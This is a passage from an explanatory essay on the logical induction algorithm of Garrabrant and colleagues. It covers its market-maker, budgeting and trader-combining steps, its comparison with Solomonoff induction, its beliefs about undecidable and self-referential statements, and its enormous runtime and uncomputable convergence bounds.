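MarketMaker limits the trader's gain, but the trader may still trade at moderate prices. Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, incorrectly summarizes the guarantee as a limit on prices, under which the trader on day n buys only shares worth more than 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and sells only shares worth less than 2⁻ⁿ. The trader that orders 0.5 − p² shares is a counterexample. On day 10, MarketMaker may set a price of 70.7 cents. The trader then buys about 0.00015 of a share and can gain less than a hundredth of a cent, even though the price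 is far below $1.

### Limiting a trader's losses

MarketMaker protects the market from one trader, but the criterion requires protection from every efficient trader. Adding all their orders together combines them into one trader, but Budgeter must first limit each trader's losses. Otherwise, one trader could gain without limit while another lost just as much, and their sum would show no gain.

Budgeter's inputs are a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number, the trader's strategies up to today, the prices on earlier days, and the theorems published so far. It returns a strategy for today. In each plausible world, the trader has b dollars plus or minus whatever its earlier trades are worth there. If today's order could lose more than the trader has left in some plausible world, Budgeter multiplies the whole order by

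(money left in that world) ÷ (today's loss in that world).

If this happens in several worlds, Budgeter uses the smallest ratio. From the next day on, it returns no trades for this trader, even if a later theorem rules out the world in which the trader would have lost its money. A budgeted trader therefore makes at most one reduced trade.

The trader described earlier buys shares at 40 cents, sells them at 60, and multiplies its stake by ten each time. Suppose it has a $5 budget and buys each batch in a single day. It buys ten shares for $4 and sells them for $6, so it now has $7. It then orders 100 shares for $40, all of which it could lose. Budgeter multiplies this order by 7/40, so the trader buys 17.5 shares and then stops trading. At worst it loses the $7, for a net loss of $5.

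Today's possible loss depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not set yet, so the reduction must also be a formula in those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this formula needs only the operations allowed in trading strategies, so the result is still a continuous strategy and MarketMaker can set prices against it.

They prove three facts about Budgeter.

1. If a trader's net worth stays above −b dollars in every plausible world, Budgeter leaves its orders unchanged.
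2. In every plausible world, a trader with a budget of b dollars has a net worth of at least −b dollars.
3. If a trader exploits the market, it still does so with some whole-dollar budget. Exploiting requires limited losses, so a large enough budget never restricts the trader.

### Adding up all efficient traders

TradingFirm needs a list of all the efficiently computable traders. Such a list is hard to make because no program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by listing pairs of a program and a polynomial f. On day n, TradingFirm runs the program for at most f(n) steps. If the program produces a valid trading strategy in that time, TradingFirm uses it. Otherwise, the trader makes no trade that day. The time limit makes every pair an efficient trader, and every efficient trader is on the list because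 some polynomial gives its program enough time.

The trader in place k starts trading on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. Since nobody knows in advance how large a budget a given trader needs, TradingFirm uses infinitely many copies of each, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of the copy of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds everything up:

TradingFirm's order on day n = Σₖ Σᵦ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · (order of trader k with a budget of b dollars).

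The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but a program can compute it. From the formulas for a trader's orders, TradingFirm can compute an upper bound C on what the trader could have lost by day n at any prices. All copies with budgets above C place the same unreduced order, and their weights add up to 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᶜ. TradingFirm replaces these orders with a single order at that weight.

TradingFirm's own losses are limited too. At worst, the copy with budget b loses b dollars, and its weight reduces this to b·2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars. Over all budgets and traders, these losses add up to

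(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) = 1 × 2 = $2.

Each day, LIA first runs TradingFirm, which computes its combined strategy from the earlier prices and the theorems published so far. MarketMaker then sets that day's prices to counter that strategy. TradingFirm takes far longer to run than the traders on its list, but the proof still holds because MarketMaker can counter any computable strategy of the right form.

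### Why no efficient trader exploits these prices

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some efficient trader exploits LIA's prices.

1. The trader is somewhere on the list, say in place k. TradingFirm leaves out its trades before day k, which changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it still exploits the market.
2. Its losses are limited, so for some b, the copy with a budget of b dollars also exploits the market.
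3. Everything else in TradingFirm loses at most $2 in total. In every plausible world, TradingFirm's net worth is therefore at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times this copy's net worth, minus $2.
4. The copy's plausible net worth has no upper limit. Multiplying it by a fixed positive number and subtracting $2 doesn't change that, so TradingFirm's plausible net worth has no upper limit either.
5. But MarketMaker sets the prices so that TradingFirm's net worth is always below $1. This is a contradiction, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

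The same inequality limits how much each trader can make. Since TradingFirm is always worth less than $1, the copy of trader k with budget b is always worth less than 3·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. With a $1 budget, the limit is $12 for the first trader on the list and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth. The criterion only requires that some limit exist, and limits this large guarantee little about LIA's early prices.

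### A market with two traders

A small example shows how LIA's prices change as traders make and lose money. Suppose TradingFirm has only two traders, both active from day 1 with $1 budgets, and both trade only in a statement φ. At price p, one orders 0.8 − p shares every day and the other orders 0.4 − p. The 80-cent trader has weight 1/4 and the 40-cent trader has weight 1/8, as they would if they were in places 1 and 2 on the list. Their combined order is

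(0.8 − p)/4 + (0.4 − p)/8 = 0.25 − 0.375p,

which is zero when p = 2/3. At about 67 cents, the 80-cent trader buys 0.133 shares and the 40-cent trader sells 0.267. After weighting, both orders come to 0.033 shares, so they cancel. MarketMaker doesn't need to find exactly two-thirds. On day 10 its allowance is about a tenth of a cent, and any price from 66 to 67 cents meets it.

Suppose the deductive process publishes φ on day 6, so that φ is true in every plausible world from then on. At a price of 67 cents, the 80-cent trader gains 4.4 cents a day and the 40-cent trader loses 8.9 cents a day. By the end of day 11, the 40-cent trader has lost 97.8 cents of its dollar. On day 12 Budgeter cuts that trader's order to about a quarter of its size, and the trader's account is closed from day 13 on.

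| Day | 80-cent trader | 40-cent trader | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | buys 0.133 shares | sells 0.267 shares | 66.7 cents |
| 12 | buys 0.045 shares | sells 0.091 shares | 75.5 cents |
| 13 onwards | orders nothing | account closed | 80 cents |

By this point the 80-cent trader has gained 50 cents and the 40-cent trader has lost $1. Weighted by 1/4 and 1/8, both amounts are 12.5 cents, so TradingFirm has neither gained nor lost. Without budgets, the price would have stayed at 67 cents and the 80-cent trader would have exploited the market, gaining 4.4 cents a day forever, even though TradingFirm never made a profit.

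In the full algorithm, each trader also has copies with larger budgets, so losses reduce its influence gradually. Each dollar a trader loses halves its weight. With all copies included, the two weights start at 1/2 and 1/4, and the price is again 67 cents. Once the 40-cent trader has lost $1, its weight falls to 1/8 and the price rises to 72 cents. The price is about 76 cents after a $2 loss and about 78 cents after a $3 loss.

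Winning money doesn't increase a trader's weight, but it does give the trader more to lose later. In the version with $1 budgets, the price has stopped at 80 cents although φ is a published theorem, because neither trader will pay more. Suppose another trader joins on day 13 with weight 1/16 and orders 1 − p shares of φ. The price rises to 84 cents, so the 80-cent trader starts to sell and loses 0.64 cents a day. With its $1 budget and the 50 cents it won earlier, it lasts 235 days, and then the price goes to $1. The full algorithm has many more traders, but its prices can also lag behind what the deductive process has published.

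### How LIA compares with Solomonoff's mixture

Garrabrant and colleagues describe LIA as a Solomonoff-style approach to logical uncertainty. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting a sequence of observations, such as a string of 0s and 1s. It averages the predictions of all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis had given that observation. The weighted average predicts as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error.

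Like Solomonoff's mixture, LIA combines an infinite list of programs, gives later ones smaller weights, and reduces the influence of those that do badly. A hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture loses half its weight whenever it gives probability 1/2 to what happens, much as a trader in LIA loses half its weight with each dollar it loses. Both methods start with no information about their subject. If someone numbers the basic statements of arithmetic and connects LIA to a theorem prover, LIA receives only a stream of facts such as "statement 92305 or statement 19666 is true" and "statement 8517 is false". Its prices for arithmetical statements eventually become accurate from these facts alone.

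Every hypothesis in Solomonoff's mixture has to predict the whole sequence, whereas a trader in LIA need only correct one kind of mistake in the market's prices. The prices a trader responds to already reflect all the traders' orders, including its own. The predictions of Solomonoff's hypotheses don't depend on the mixture's predictions.

This makes LIA's prices harder to compute from its parts than Solomonoff's mixture, which is a weighted average once the individual predictions and weights are known. LIA has to solve for prices at which all the orders balance. The 67 cents in the two-trader example is a weighted average of 80 and 40 cents only because both traders change their orders at the same rate as the price moves. If the 40-cent trader ordered ten times as many shares, the price would be about 47 cents. A trader can gain influence by betting more, but it then spends its budget faster.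 The 40-cent trader would lose 36 cents a day if φ were true, and its dollar would run out on the third day.

LIA also penalizes complicated programs more heavily than Solomonoff's mixture does. The mixture gives a 20-bit program a weight of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. If TradingFirm's list put shorter programs first, a 20-bit program could have a million others ahead of it, and its starting weight would be about 2 to the power of minus one million. The proof doesn't depend on these particular weights, but it does need the total possible loss to be finite.

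LIA is computable and Solomonoff's mixture is not because LIA's traders have time limits. Solomonoff's mixture includes programs that may run forever without giving a prediction, and no general method can identify them all. A version of his mixture with time limits on its programs would be computable too.

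## What does a logical inductor believe about unprovable statements and about itself?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their results about a logical inductor's prices from the criterion alone, so the results hold for LIA and for any other market that meets it. To prove that the prices have a property, they usually describe an efficient trader that would exploit any market without it.

### Where the prices settle

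The price of every statement φ approaches a limit, written P∞(φ). Otherwise the price would cross back and forth between two fixed levels forever, and the trader described earlier, which never holds more than one share, would profit from every swing.

These limits are coherent. The proof uses a trader for each of three conditions.

- The limit is 1 for every theorem. At any lower price, a trader could profit by buying a share every day, as in the earlier example of "1+1=2" at 50 cents.
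- The limit is 0 for every statement that the axioms refute. Otherwise a trader could sell a share every day once the refutation was out.
- If φ and ψ can't both be true, the limit for "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limits. Suppose φ settled at 30 cents, ψ at 20 and "φ or ψ" at 60. Once the process has ruled out "φ and ψ", a trader can sell a share of "φ or ψ" for 60 cents and buy one share each of φ and ψ for 50. What it owns then pays exactly what it owes in every plausible world, so it keeps 10 cents and can do the same again the next day.

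Gaifman showed in 1964 that values meeting these conditions form a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms. P∞ is therefore coherent in the classical sense, and it assigns probability 1 to the correct value of every digit of π. A program that assigns every statement probability 0 until it finds a proof never becomes coherent. It eventually assigns 1 to every theorem, including "φ or not φ", but if φ is undecidable, it leaves both φ and "not φ" at 0 forever.

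No program can compute P∞ to a guaranteed accuracy. If one could, we could use it to go through the statements of arithmetic in order and add each one or its negation to a list, picking whichever looked more probable given the list so far. The list would be a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can produce one.

### Undecidable statements keep a price between 0 and 1

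A logical inductor's limiting price for an undecidable statement φ is strictly between $0 and $1. It can't be $0 because, as explained earlier, a trader could then buy ever more shares for less than a dollar in total. For example, the trader could spend 50 cents on φ when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents when it drops below 25, and so on, getting at least one share with each purchase. The same strategy applied to "not φ" keeps the price of φ from approaching $1.

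This guarantee applies only to the limit of the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the criterion. LIA lists non-zero prices for only finitely many statements each day, so it always gives probability 0 to infinitely many statements that nobody has refuted. The theorem rules out a price that converges to 0 without a refutation or to 1 without a proof.

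How far the limit stays from 0 depends on how complicated the statement is. If κ(φ) is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and the axioms don't refute φ, then

P∞(φ) ≥ C·2^(−κ(φ))

for some constant C above zero that is the same for all statements. The theorem doesn't give its size.

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation for mathematics, has infinitely many axioms, so giving each one a positive probability doesn't guarantee that the whole theory has positive probability. If a reasoner gave each axiom an independent probability of one half, the probability of all of them together would be zero. For any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, a logical inductor keeps the probability that the first n axioms all hold above some fixed positive number, however large n is.

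A logical inductor can also estimate how likely a statement φ would be under an extra assumption ψ. The price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The cap is needed because the ratio can exceed 1 on early days. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor over the original axioms plus ψ.

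### Observations as undecidable statements

The same results let P∞ predict observations. Add to the language symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that the axioms never mention, and let bₖ stand for "the kth observation is a 1". The probability of the string 01101 is then the limiting price of "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅". Write M(σ) for the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives a string σ. There is a constant C above zero such that, for every finite string,

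P∞(σ) ≥ C·M(σ).

If C were 1/1000, for example, P∞ would always give the observed sequence at least a thousandth of the probability the mixture gives it, even after a million observations.

The reverse inequality fails for every constant, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of infinite sequences that encode complete, consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, while Solomonoff's mixture M gives that set probability zero. A program can approximate M from below, so if M gave the set positive probability, a program could randomly generate such an extension with positive probability, which is impossible. So one can't get good beliefs about arithmetic by conditioning M on the axioms one by one. M's probability for the growing list of axioms would go to zero, and probabilities conditional on that list could behave badly.

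P∞ beats the mixture M, but no program can compute either one, and no single day's prices are guaranteed to do the same. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues note that P∞ ranks above M in the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies problems by how far they are from being computable.

### A true statement that never reaches certainty

Logical inductors do not satisfy Gaifman's condition, which requires a reasoner to approach certainty in a universal claim as it confirms more and more of its cases. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* states this condition exactly: the probability of the universal claim must equal the greatest lower bound, over all finite collections of its cases, of the probability that every case in the collection holds.

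The claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent can be written as "for every n, no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols". Nearly all mathematicians believe it. For any particular n, a program can check every proof with n or fewer symbols, so each case is a theorem and its price goes to $1. The same is true of any finite collection of cases, so Gaifman's condition requires the price of the whole claim to go to $1 too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. If its axioms are true of the whole numbers, it can't refute its consistency either, so the claim is undecidable and a logical inductor's price for it converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1.

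A trader that buys a share in the claim every day doesn't exploit the market, even though the claim is true, because the trader's losses keep growing in the worlds where the claim is false. The deductive process never rules out all such worlds, because the supposed proof of a contradiction in them has a non-standard length, which is larger than every ordinary number, and checking ordinary cases never reaches it.

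Sawin and Demski proved a theorem about computable schemes, meaning those a program can carry out. If such a scheme converges on believing every true universal claim with checkable cases, and its limits obey some plausible coherence conditions, then it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true statements of the form "for every x there is a y". The theorem rules out a compromise that a defender of Gaifman's demand might propose for these schemes, which is to accept certainty about true statements as harmless and require only that no true statement's probability sink to 0. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarizes the result, which came out of a workshop in July 2013.

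"Program q halts on every input" has this form, because it means that for every input, there is a number of steps after which q has halted. Such statements show why the theorem should hold.

1. Suppose q runs forever on some input, say 5. Then "for every y, q is still running on input 5 after y steps" is a true universal claim with checkable cases, so its price goes to $1.
2. That claim contradicts "q halts on every input", whose price must therefore go to 0. The same happens for every program that fails to halt on some input.
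3. Suppose that for every program that does halt on all inputs, the price of the true statement settled at 1 cent or more. One could then test any q by watching the price, answering "yes" on days when it is above half a cent and "no" otherwise. The answer might change many times, but it would eventually settle on the right one.
4. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for every q, even if it may change its answer any finite number of times. So for some program that halts on every input, the price of that true statement settles below 1 cent.

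The same argument works for any amount smaller than a cent, and with a little more care it yields a true statement whose price converges to 0. No true axioms can refute that statement, so the scheme is dogmatic in ruling it out.

Hutter and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition, but no program can even converge to their probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues drop the condition and keep computability, which seems the better choice for a theory of reasoners who have to produce a number by some deadline. Their reasoner can also take as a new axiom either that Peano arithmetic is consistent or that it is inconsistent, and continue assigning probabilities. A reasoner already certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent couldn't do this after adding the axiom that it is inconsistent.

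### Prices for statements about prices

A logical inductor also prices statements about its own prices, which Peano arithmetic can express. For each day n, take the claim "the price of φ on day n is between 60 and 80 cents". Theorems guarantee sensible prices only for the series of claims as a whole, since on any given day the market may not yet reflect how that day's claim is connected to φ. The guarantee also allows for a margin that shrinks to zero over time. Once the margin is down to 1 cent, the claim's price is close to $1 if φ costs 70 cents that day and close to 0 if φ costs 85 cents, but it could be anything if φ costs 79.5 cents.

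That small region of doubt saves the market from paradox. Let χₙ be the statement "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Continuous trading ensures that a workable price exists, as with the 50-cent version earlier, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of χₙ tends to 80 cents. If the price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader buying a share each time would gain at least 25 cents per share. If it were 85 cents or more on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader selling a share each time would keep at least 85 cents per share. The trader can phase in its orders gradually between 75 and 80 cents, or between 80 and 85, so the continuity requirement doesn't prevent these trades. The same argument works for smaller gaps and for any rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1.

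The price on a given day is still either below 80 cents or not. The proportion of true statements among χ₁, …, χₙ repeatedly returns to about 80 percent, and whenever it does, the price has been slightly below 80 cents on about four days in five. No efficient trader can profit by predicting which days those will be. After day n, χₙ is a statement about a finished computation, and its price goes to $1 or $0.

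Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a situation where a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks you how likely it is that, at ten tomorrow morning, you'll be less than 80 percent sure of this very claim. Being at least 80 percent sure would make the claim false, and being less sure would make it true, so your confidence ends up so close to 80 percent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show you above or below it.

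### Trust in later prices

Someone who expects to think a statement more likely tomorrow should think it more likely today. Ordinary probability theory guarantees this for a reasoner who learns from observations. A logical inductor's prices also change as it computes for longer, so the guarantee requires a definition of what today's prices imply about a later price.

Let X be any quantity between 0 and 1 that the axioms determine, such as the output of a long computation. Garrabrant and colleagues define its expected value on day n by averaging n prices:

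Eₙ(X) = (1/n)·[Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)].

Suppose that on day 4 "X > 0" costs $1, "X > 1/4" costs 80 cents, "X > 1/2" costs 40 cents and "X > 3/4" costs 20 cents. The expected value is the average of these prices, 0.6. Averaging avoids a problem with the perhaps more natural method of multiplying the price of each narrow range by its midpoint and adding up the results. An early market might put a high price on several ranges at once, and that total could then exceed 1.

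X can be one of the market's own later prices. Suppose a program can efficiently write out a series of statements φ₁, φ₂, …, and each is assigned a later day, such as day 2ⁿ for φₙ. The gap between today's price of φₙ and today's expected value of its price on the later day provably shrinks to zero as n grows. If φₙ costs 40 cents while its expected later price is 50, a trader can buy a share for 40 cents and sell a bundle of shares that will be worth whatever φₙ costs on the later day for about 50 cents. On that day, the trader sells φₙ for almost exactly what it owes on the bundle and keeps about 10 cents.

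This alone is a weak kind of trust. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner who assigns φ a probability of 50 percent today. She is sure that she will later have time to work out whether φ is true, but will then react insanely, giving it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. On average, she expects to assign φ 50 percent later, the same as today, even though she has no confidence in her later self.

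Logical inductors satisfy a stronger condition, which is roughly that

P(φ now, given that its later price will be above p) ≥ p.

Suppose φ costs 10 cents, and "the price of φ will later be above 95 cents" costs 4 cents. Then the conjunction of the two should cost at least 95 percent of 4 cents, or 3.8 cents. If news arrived that the later price would be that high, today's price of φ would jump from 10 cents to at least 95.

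Taken literally, the condition is false for self-referential statements. Let χ be the statement that its own later price will be below 50 cents. If the later price will be 50 cents or more, χ is false, so its probability given that fact should be 0, but the condition requires at least one half. The theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp threshold with a ramp, so that a later price counts fully only if it exceeds p by a set margin, and proportionally if it exceeds p by less. The later price of χ will be so close to 50 cents that any excess counts for almost nothing. The inductor can therefore rely on its later prices except on paradoxes like χ, where it can correct a later price if it knows that price exactly.

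### Why Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out

A formal proof system would trust itself if it proved, for every φ, that if the system can prove φ, then φ is true. When φ is a contradiction, this amounts to proving that the system can't prove a contradiction, which means that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system can prove its own consistency if it is strong enough to do arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

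A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic prices bounded versions of the claim that the axioms are consistent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1 if the axioms are consistent. Each of these statements is then a theorem, and a program can write it down quickly even if checking it would take longer than the age of the universe. Suppose a trader buys a share whenever the price is below 99 cents, then waits for the deductive process to confirm the statement before buying again. The trader gains at least a cent each time and never has more than 99 cents at risk, so in a logical inductor the price can drop below 99 cents only finitely often.

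The same is true of stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to believe that ZFC is consistent up to any such bound, even though ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that these results are unimpressive on their own, because a program could match them by treating every theory as consistent until it finds a contradiction. But that program would be wrong about an inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction. If a program can efficiently write out a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's day-n price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to $1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for anyone to have found by day n.

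None of this conflicts with Gödel's theorem, which rules out a proof of the unbounded claim. Peano arithmetic proves every bounded version by brute force, and a high price never adds a theorem to the deductive process. The market's trust in its later prices is also a pattern in the prices, approximate on any given day, and doesn't give Peano arithmetic a proof that those prices are right. The price of the unbounded claim stays below $1 however close the bounded versions get to it, because some worlds with non-standard numbers satisfy every bounded version but not the unbounded claim.

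## How much computation does it need, and when do its guarantees take hold?

A logical inductor needs an enormous amount of computation to produce a single day's prices, and no program can calculate in advance how many days it will take for the prices to become any good. Garrabrant and colleagues concede both points, writing that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds".

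### The work of one day

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for LIA's running time. They designed the algorithm to make the proofs clear, and they call its running time "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists traders and MarketMaker tries prices. The estimates below are rough illustrations that don't come from their paper.

The search for prices is the most obvious use of computation. In the earlier market with two traders and one statement, any price from 66 to 67 cents was good enough on day 10. By day 20, MarketMaker's allowance has shrunk to about a ten-thousandth of a cent, and the acceptable prices span only about a thousandth of a cent. A search through evenly spaced prices could then take almost 90,000 tries. If the same two traders traded in ten statements, MarketMaker, which tries whole price lists, might have to try more than 10⁴⁹ of them.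 A person would price these ten statements separately, but a general method can't always do so, because an order for one statement may depend on the prices of all the others.

MarketMaker also checks each list against every combination of truth values, and 50 statements have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Trying them all is unnecessary, because MarketMaker's limit has to hold in every world, even contradictory ones. The trader's best case is therefore the world where everything it buys is true and everything it sells is false, and one pass through the order finds that world.

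Budgeter has no such shortcut. It must compute the trader's worst loss among the plausible worlds, which requires finding the combinations of truth values that are consistent with the published theorems. This is a version of the satisfiability problem, for which every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. With 100 linked statements there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Budgeter's output is also very long, because the paper's formula has a term for every plausible combination.

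The number of traders also grows, with TradingFirm running n of them on day n, each for as many steps as its own polynomial allows. The list of traders covers every polynomial time limit, so one trader may take up to n¹⁰ steps and a later one up to n¹⁰⁰. Some of the programs on the list never halt and run until they reach their limit every day, so no single polynomial bounds TradingFirm's running time.

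A cleverer design could cut much of this work, but no logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can run in polynomial time. If one did, an efficient trader could compute its prices in advance and exploit the market through self-referential statements like χ, as explained earlier.

### Why nobody can compute a deadline

Many of the theorems about logical inductors concern a series of statements, with the nth statement priced on day n. Suppose that each day brings seven statements about a long computation, and that exactly three of each day's seven are true, though it is hard to tell which three. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the seven prices on day n add up to nearly $3 once n is large enough, as long as a program can write the statements out quickly. This holds even if the computation itself would take too long for anyone to run. The guarantee is strong in that the prices fit the pattern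 before they settle on the individual answers, but the theorem gives no bound on how large n has to be.

*Logical Induction* proves that no program can take any statement φ and any margin and return a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. Such a program could be used to decide whether any φ is a theorem, which is impossible in general, by running two searches side by side. One search looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin such that the price of φ falls outside it after the day the program returned. If φ is not a theorem, the second search eventually succeeds, because the price of φ converges to less than $1.

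1. The first search looks for a proof of φ. If φ is a theorem, this search eventually succeeds.
2. The second asks for the deadline with a margin of 10 cents, then 1 cent, then a tenth of a cent and so on, and computes prices after each deadline. It stops if it finds a price that is too low for a theorem.
3. If φ isn't a theorem, its price settles somewhere below $1, for example at 99.5 cents. After the deadline for a tenth of a cent, a theorem would cost more than 99.9 cents, so the second search eventually stops.

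One of the two searches always ends, and we can tell whether φ is a theorem from which one does. No program can decide this for every statement of arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

A market might still have the right price for some theorem on day 3 and keep it forever. But the result rules out a method for computing how many days are enough for every statement. More computation per day might reduce that number, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave the exact trade-off as an open problem, but no amount of computation would make the number computable for every statement.

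The guarantee about calibration is weaker still. For a series of statements that the axioms can prove or disprove, the average error in the prices is guaranteed only to keep returning close to zero, and it might drift away in between. The average does tend to zero if it includes only days spaced far enough apart that a calculation can settle each statement before the next included day.

### How long a good trader takes to matter

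LIA's own weights give a better idea of the delay. The calculations here are again illustrations based on the algorithm's definitions. Suppose the first trader to identify every statement in some series as true is number 100 on TradingFirm's list. It can't trade before day 100, and the weights of all its copies add up to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

If nobody else trades in these statements, the tiny weight hardly matters. On day 100, MarketMaker can ignore an order for one share, because the order could add no more than that day's allowance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ dollars to TradingFirm's gains. If the trader's first order comes on day 107, the allowance is 128 times smaller, and MarketMaker has to set the price above 99 cents.

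The result is very different when another trader bets the other way. Suppose trader 1, whose copies have a total weight of 1/2, trades as if each of these statements were worth 40 cents, ordering 0.4 − p shares at price p. Trader 100 starts with a dollar and bets nearly all its money on each statement. Its first bets are too small to move the price noticeably from 40 cents, so each win multiplies its money by about two and a half. It needs roughly 3 × 10²⁹ dollars to push the price to 90 cents, which takes about 78 wins in a row. Trader 1 loses almost nothing while the price is near 40 cents, because it sells almost no shares at that price.

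Trader 100 needs 78 wins, and it has to wait for the result of each bet before it can reinvest the winnings. Suppose the deductive process doesn't settle the statement for day n until day 2ⁿ. A bet placed on day 100 then pays off on day 2¹⁰⁰, which is about day 10³⁰. A second bet, placed that day, pays off on a day whose number has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, and the trader still needs 76 more wins after that.

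Assuming that a program is number 100 on the list is also very optimistic. A 1,000-bit program is about 125 characters, or a line or two of code. If the list puts shorter programs first, about 10³⁰¹ others could come before it, and it wouldn't start trading until about day 10³⁰¹. Even if LIA had computed a day's prices every nanosecond since the universe began, it would have reached only about day 4 × 10²⁶.

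### Why no finite record can show that a market qualifies

The earlier example of setting every price to 0 on day 23 illustrates what Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations. Replacing a logical inductor's prices with nonsense on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. To see why this holds for a market such as LIA, whose daily lists contain only finitely many non-zero prices, we can suppose that some efficient trader exploits the altered market.

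A second trader can make no trades on the altered days and then copy every trade the first one makes. Some of the first trader's later trades may depend on the nonsense prices, so the second trader's program includes a table of those prices. After the last altered day, the two markets have the same prices, so the two traders make the same gains and losses. The first trader's earlier gains or losses are limited, so if its total gains are unlimited, the second trader's are too. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

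The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day. For example, a program that prices every statement at 50 cents for a trillion days and then switches to LIA's prices is a logical inductor. A program that gives LIA's prices for a trillion days and then prices every statement at 50 cents forever is not, even though it is the only one of the two that gives LIA's prices during the first trillion days.

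No record of past prices, however long, can show whether a market meets the criterion, because any record, however good or bad its prices, could be the start of a market that meets it or of one that doesn't. Ordinary standards for forecasters, such as a score over their last thousand predictions, can be checked from a record. Showing that a program is a logical inductor requires a proof from the program's definition, such as the one Garrabrant and colleagues gave for LIA.

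### Teaching code and cheaper versions

People have nevertheless run the algorithm on toy problems. Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python*, which accompanies a guide for software engineers, favours simplicity over efficiency. Its sample run processes two updates about the colour of the sky and the shape of the world. After the first update, "the sky is blue" costs $1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" costs nothing. A bookmaker could sell a share of the first statement for $1, take a share of the second for free, and be at least a dollar ahead in every case. The criterion allows a Dutch book like this on any given day, and two updates are far too few to judge the algorithm's long-run behaviour.

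Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the method would work in the same way if traders were limited to linear time instead of polynomial time. A linear-time trader takes a number of steps at most proportional to n. The resulting market would lack some of the properties they prove. They also consider simpler trading formulas, and traders who receive sample truth values drawn according to the prices instead of seeing the prices themselves.

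A much smaller market would remove some of the delays. Suppose a designer picks ten traders by hand and gives them equal weights and a dollar each. If one trader bets on the pattern from the earlier example and another still bets on a price of 40 cents, the first can push the price above 99 cents with its first bet, instead of after dozens of wins. But the market may never learn a pattern that none of the ten traders bets on, and the theorems that rely on the full list of efficient traders no longer apply. Budgeter's work on linked statements also remains hard, although it would be manageable in a domain with few statements.

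Garrabrant and colleagues propose roughly this kind of experiment. The experimenter would choose a narrow subject and a collection of constant-time and linear-time traders, then use gradient descent, a standard method that improves an answer in small steps, to find approximately stable prices. The researchers call it an open empirical question whether such a program would learn to follow logical patterns in practice.

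A brief search found no report of this experiment, no implementation intended for real use, and no new result from 2025 or 2026 on how much computation a logical inductor needs. Much of the later work has appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, whose index of posts on logical induction runs to September 2026. The index includes several new theoretical posts, but judging by their titles, none from those two years presents an implementation or a result about running time. A more thorough search might still find one.

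### How far the comparison with Solomonoff excuses the cost

Garrabrant and colleagues reply that they never intended logical inductors for practical use. They say logical inductors should be compared with Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run, not with efficient tools for everyday probability problems. Versions of Solomonoff's method for combining many predictors are now common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will provide a similar method for building models that respect logical constraints. They also argue that scientists can more easily design reliable systems if they can relate their shortcuts to an ideal method that is known to behave well.

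This is a fair defence of publishing an impractical algorithm. LIA shows that a program can meet the criterion, and its slowness doesn't weaken that result. But the comparison is less favourable in two respects.

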